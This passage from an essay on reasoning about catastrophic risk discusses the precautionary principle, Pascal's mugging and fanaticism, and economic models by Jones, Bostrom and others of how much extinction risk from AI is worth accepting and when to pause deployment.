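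Nassim Taleb and four colleagues took a stricter position in a 2014 paper on genetically modified crops. They distinguished local harm from "ruin", a loss that spreads through a whole system and allows no recovery. If each exposure to a technology has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing ruin, the chance of ruin after 10,000 exposures is about 63 percent, and it approaches certainty as the exposures continue. They concluded that no benefit can justify a repeated risk of ruin. They applied this rule to modified crops but thought ordinary risk management was enough for nuclear power, because its accidents are local.

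The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the chance of ruin never falls and that people keep taking the risk. A one-in-a-billion risk taken only once remains one in a billion. Applying the principle also requires a way to decide which technologies carry a real chance of ruin. Nobody can prove that an action has exactly zero chance of ending the world, so a ban on every such chance would forbid everything. Most of the dispute about modified crops is therefore about whether they could cause ruin, which the principle cannot settle.

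Neil Manson made a related objection in *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002). If the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to require a precaution, an equally speculative catastrophe that the precaution might cause is enough to forbid it. A strict climate treaty, for example, might cause an economic crisis that leads to nuclear war, so the precautionary principle would both require and forbid the treaty. Manson compared the reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. The standard reply to Pascal is that another god might punish believers.

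The philosopher Stephen Gardiner argues that precaution should respond only to realistic outcomes, which in some cases restores the difference between the two sides. Biologists can explain in molecular detail why mirror bacteria might escape the immune system, and nobody can explain as well how not making them would destroy civilisation. The two sides are closer for AI. A worldwide ban might fail in secret, provoke a war or delay defences against other dangers, and none of these stories is much more speculative than some accounts of how AI would take control. Cremer and Kemp use the term "response risk" for the danger that a remedy does more harm than good. Manson's objection therefore defeats arguments from bare possibility, but evidence of how either side's catastrophe would happen can still count.

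### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

Expected loss avoids some of these problems because it gives less weight to less likely stories. But a large enough outcome can outweigh almost any small probability. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), Bostrom imagines a mugger who asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in return. Pascal thinks the chance that the mugger will keep this promise is one in 10 quadrillion. Multiplying the two gives an expected gain of 100 happy days, which is worth far more to Pascal than his wallet, so he hands it over.

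The mugger can overcome any doubt by promising more, as long as Pascal's doubt doesn't grow faster than the promise. Philosophers call the general view behind this "fanaticism". On this view, a gamble with any chance of winning above zero, however small, is better than any certain benefit, however great, if the gamble's finite prize is good enough. Most people find this absurd, but Hayden Wilkinson defended it in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) because rejecting it also has strange consequences.

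Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show the difficulty in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*. In a version of their story, a dying person has a ticket that guarantees one more year of life. Someone offers to exchange it for a ticket for ten times as many years, with 99.9 percent of the previous chance of getting them. The exchange seems good, and so does the next one on the same terms. After 50,000 exchanges, the ticket is for an unimaginably long life, but the chance of receiving it is less than one in 10^21.

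To avoid this result, the person could reject one of the exchanges, but then a tiny loss of probability would outweigh an enormous gain. Or they could hold that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is worse than the first, which makes "better than" inconsistent over a series of comparisons. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that every theory has to accept one of these three unpleasant results.

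Some estimates of future lives are even larger than Sagan's. Cremer and Kemp cite one of 10^58 happy digital minds if humanity's descendants spread through space. By that estimate, a project with a one in 10^40 chance of securing such a future would outweigh saving everyone now alive. Someone who rejects fanaticism has good reason to reject that argument.

Many researchers reply that they don't need it because the probabilities they have in mind are not tiny. Even the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave human extinction by 2100 a median probability of 1 percent, and people routinely take precautions against much smaller risks, such as dying on a single car journey. This is a good reply when the question is whether humanity as a whole should act.

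It is weaker for an individual, because the chance of a catastrophe differs from the chance that one action will prevent it. A government might reduce a 1 percent risk by a tenth, lowering the chance of catastrophe by one in 1,000. A single donor might lower it by less than one in a billion. The donation could still be worthwhile if billions of lives depended on the result, just as voting can be worthwhile in a large election. But the donor would then be relying on reasoning much closer to the mugger's.

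### What AI growth might be worth

All these arguments give reasons to prevent a loss. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Charles Jones weighs the danger of AI against what people would give up by stopping it. In his first model, each year of running AI raises consumption by 10 percent but carries a 1 percent chance of ending humanity.

Judging by the value of preventing a death, a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times a person's yearly consumption. A 1 percent chance of losing that is an expected loss of 6 percent of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10 percent gain, so people should run the AI. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the expected loss is 12 percent, and they should stop at once. Jones stresses that he made up both risk figures to illustrate the argument.

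As people become richer, a year of life becomes more valuable compared with their consumption. At a 1 percent annual risk of extinction, they should stop running the AI when a year of life is worth ten times their consumption. How soon this happens depends on γ, defined as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. At γ = 1, doubling consumption halves the value of a further dollar. People would then run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one in three chance of extinction. At γ = 2, doubling consumption cuts the value of a further dollar to a quarter. People would then stop after four and a half years, having become 57 percent richer and accepted a total risk of about 4 percent.

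In Jones's second model, people face a single extinction risk at the moment they adopt AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and life expectancy is 100 years. The table shows the highest risk worth accepting if AI raises growth to 10 percent or immediately makes consumption infinite, both with and without a doubling of life expectancy to 200 years.

| γ | 10% growth, same lifespan | 10% growth, doubled lifespan | Infinite consumption, same lifespan | Infinite consumption, doubled lifespan |
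|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is greater than 1, happiness from consumption has a ceiling, so even infinite wealth adds little for people who are already rich. That is why the cut-offs in the two lower rows hardly change when growth becomes infinite.

Longer lives raise the cut-offs sharply because they offset the risk of death directly. Jones discounts the future by 1 percent a year and assumes that medical advances from AI would cut the yearly chance of dying from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The two rates are added, so a life is worth 1/0.02, or 50 discounted years, without the advances and 1/0.015, or about 67, with them. Someone who cared only about length of life would accept up to a 25 percent chance of immediate death in exchange for 67 years instead of 50. Most of the 27 to 30 percent in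 the lower rows therefore comes from medicine and little from wealth.

Giving more weight to the future can either raise or lower the acceptable risk. If AI makes people richer without extending their lives, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as the discount rate falls, because more future life is at stake. If it also extends lives, future generations benefit too, and in one of Jones's cases with very little discounting, the acceptable risk rises above 90 percent. That result partly reflects the assumption of a constant birth rate, which makes the population grow faster forever when fewer people die. In a simpler example with no discounting and a fixed number of births, doubling lifespans justifies a risk of up to 50 percent.

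Jones acknowledges that his model treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of people. Parfit's comparison of the two wars suggests why many people would disagree. The model also compares using AI with never using it, although people could wait until it was safer. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs* adds the option of waiting and, after a correction to its code in August 2025, recommends a pause in some cases.

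### When to stop waiting

A pause is worth extending as long as another year of waiting reduces the risk of launching AI by more than the other existential risks humanity faces during that year. If safety research removes a tenth of the remaining launch risk every year, and those other risks amount to 0.1 percent a year, waiting is worthwhile until the launch risk has fallen to about 1 percent. The online essay *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* likewise found that risks of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity.

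The same essay warns that selfish people should accept more risk. In the same example, a person who has a 1 percent yearly chance of dying from ordinary causes and hopes that AI will cure them has a reason to launch when the risk is still about 9 percent. The disagreement over when to launch is therefore partly about whose survival should count.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes the viewpoint of people who are already alive. He compares building superintelligence, or AI far more capable than humans, to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left, and that superintelligence could reduce their yearly chance of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that AI kills everyone, launching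 it increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that x can be as high as 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

The 97 percent figure depends on treating a 3 percent chance of living for 1,400 years, with a 97 percent chance of dying at once, as better than a near certainty of a normal lifespan. Very few people would choose an operation with those odds. The figure also depends on valuing a year of life a thousand years from now as much as next year. At a discount rate of 3 percent, with the same lifespans and a constant chance of dying each year, the highest acceptable risk falls to about 44 percent.

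In Bostrom's later models, people can wait while safety improves. The best delay is usually less than ten years unless the initial risk is very high and progress is slow. Delays are longest when safety research moves at an intermediate or fairly slow pace. They are shorter when it is fast, because the danger soon falls, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. Bostrom advises reaching human-level AI quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

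In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. A critic in an online discussion of the paper predicted that people would quote its surgery metaphor in favour of speed and forget the assumptions behind it. A reply defended the paper as a study of one part of a more complicated moral view. Bostrom writes in the preface that he had planned to analyse the timing that would minimise existential risk, but left this for future work that "might never get done".

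His earlier work suggests how different that answer could be. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he calculated that, for someone who wants as many good lives as possible over all time, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. A successful civilisation might last for billions of years, so such a delay would take up less than 1 percent of its future. Thorstad's objection applies here, since the calculation holds only if later risks are extremely low.

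What people would lose by waiting also varies between technologies. They would lose little by giving up mirror bacteria, because chemists have other ways to make the useful molecules. Delaying geoengineering would leave them exposed to whatever warming it might have prevented. Delaying AI could deprive them of a great deal if it really would cure ageing, but this benefit is as unprecedented as the danger, and estimates of it deserve the same doubt.
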